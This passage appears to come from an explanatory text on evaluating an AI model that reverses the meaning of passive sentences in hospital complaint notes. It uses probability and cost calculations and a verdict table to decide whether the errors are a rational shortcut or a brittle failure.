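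This conclusion also depends on accuracy on the plausible notes. There are 99 times as many of them, so a drop of only 0.1 points would add as many errors as the reasoning removes. A drop from 99% to 95% would add about 40 errors per 1,000 notes to save one complaint. The hospital might still accept some extra false complaints, which are easier to catch, but it should know how many.

The assistant might instead be correcting likely slips. Many clinical notes leave out small words, so "Patient reported by nurse" becomes "Patient reported nurse" if the writer drops the "by". Suppose that this happens in one such note in 500. For a note that reads "Patient reported nurse", the calculation is then:

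- The nurse made the report: 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.00198
- The patient made the report: 0.01 × 0.998 = 0.00998

The plausible reading has a probability of about 17%, so the assistant should keep the literal one. If writers dropped the "by" in 3% of these notes, that probability would rise to about 75%. The evaluator would then need to rescore the test, because some of the answers counted as errors would match what the writers meant. Even so, one correction in four would hide a real complaint, so under the expected-loss rule the assistant should ask or leave a warning. None of this excuses the original error, because a writer who meant "The nurse reported the patient" would have to insert both "was" and "by" accidentally to produce "The nurse was reported by the patient."

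Flagging doubt could also change the verdict. Suppose the assistant adds "check who made the report" to 90% of the complaints it reverses and to 2% of all other notes. Staff would then make about 21 checks per 1,000 notes and find all but 0.12 of the 1.2 reversed complaints. At one minute per check and $30 an hour, this costs about $10.50, nearly the same as the longer reasoning, and loses slightly fewer complaints. With these flags, the quick reading could be a rational shortcut. The flags would carry no information if the assistant added them to reversed complaints at the same 2% rate as other notes.

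### Reaching a verdict

The verdict depends on the combination of results:

| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Preventing the errors would cost more than the errors do, at costs the evaluator set in advance | Rational shortcut |
| Errors occur mainly where a slip is likely, the writers usually meant what the assistant wrote, and wrong guesses do little harm | Rational shortcut |
| The rule did at least as well as fuller processing on text like the training data, but implausible notes are more common here or errors cost more | Rational in training but brittle in use |
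| Errors occur where no slip is likely, a cheap check would prevent most of them, and nothing shows that the rule was ever worth using | Brittle failure |
| Errors occur mainly where a slip is likely, but the writers usually meant the literal words | Brittle failure, or rational in training but brittle in use if the training text contained more slips |
| The assistant does equally badly on plausible notes | Undecided, because plausibility may not be the cause |
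| The notes come from too few templates, or nobody can estimate the cost of an error | Undecided |

In the fifth row the tests conflict. The pattern of errors suggests sensible noisy-channel inference, but the writers' answers show that the inference is usually wrong. The writers' answers should weigh more, because only the writers can show whether the model's repairs are right here. The model could have learned to repair slips from web text that contains far more of them than this hospital's notes, and it would then produce the same pattern of errors whether or not its repairs were right. The table omits people's error rates because a mistake is no less serious when a clerk makes it too.

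The assistant belongs in the fourth row as first described, without useful flags. It reverses the meaning of passive sentences even when no likely slip explains the reversal, and $10 of extra reasoning would prevent a complaint. The hospital can't inspect the training data, so it has no evidence that the rule was worth using on that data. The verdict is a brittle failure, and the hospital should switch on the longer reasoning. It should then test the assistant on new notes, because it chose this remedy based on results from the old ones.
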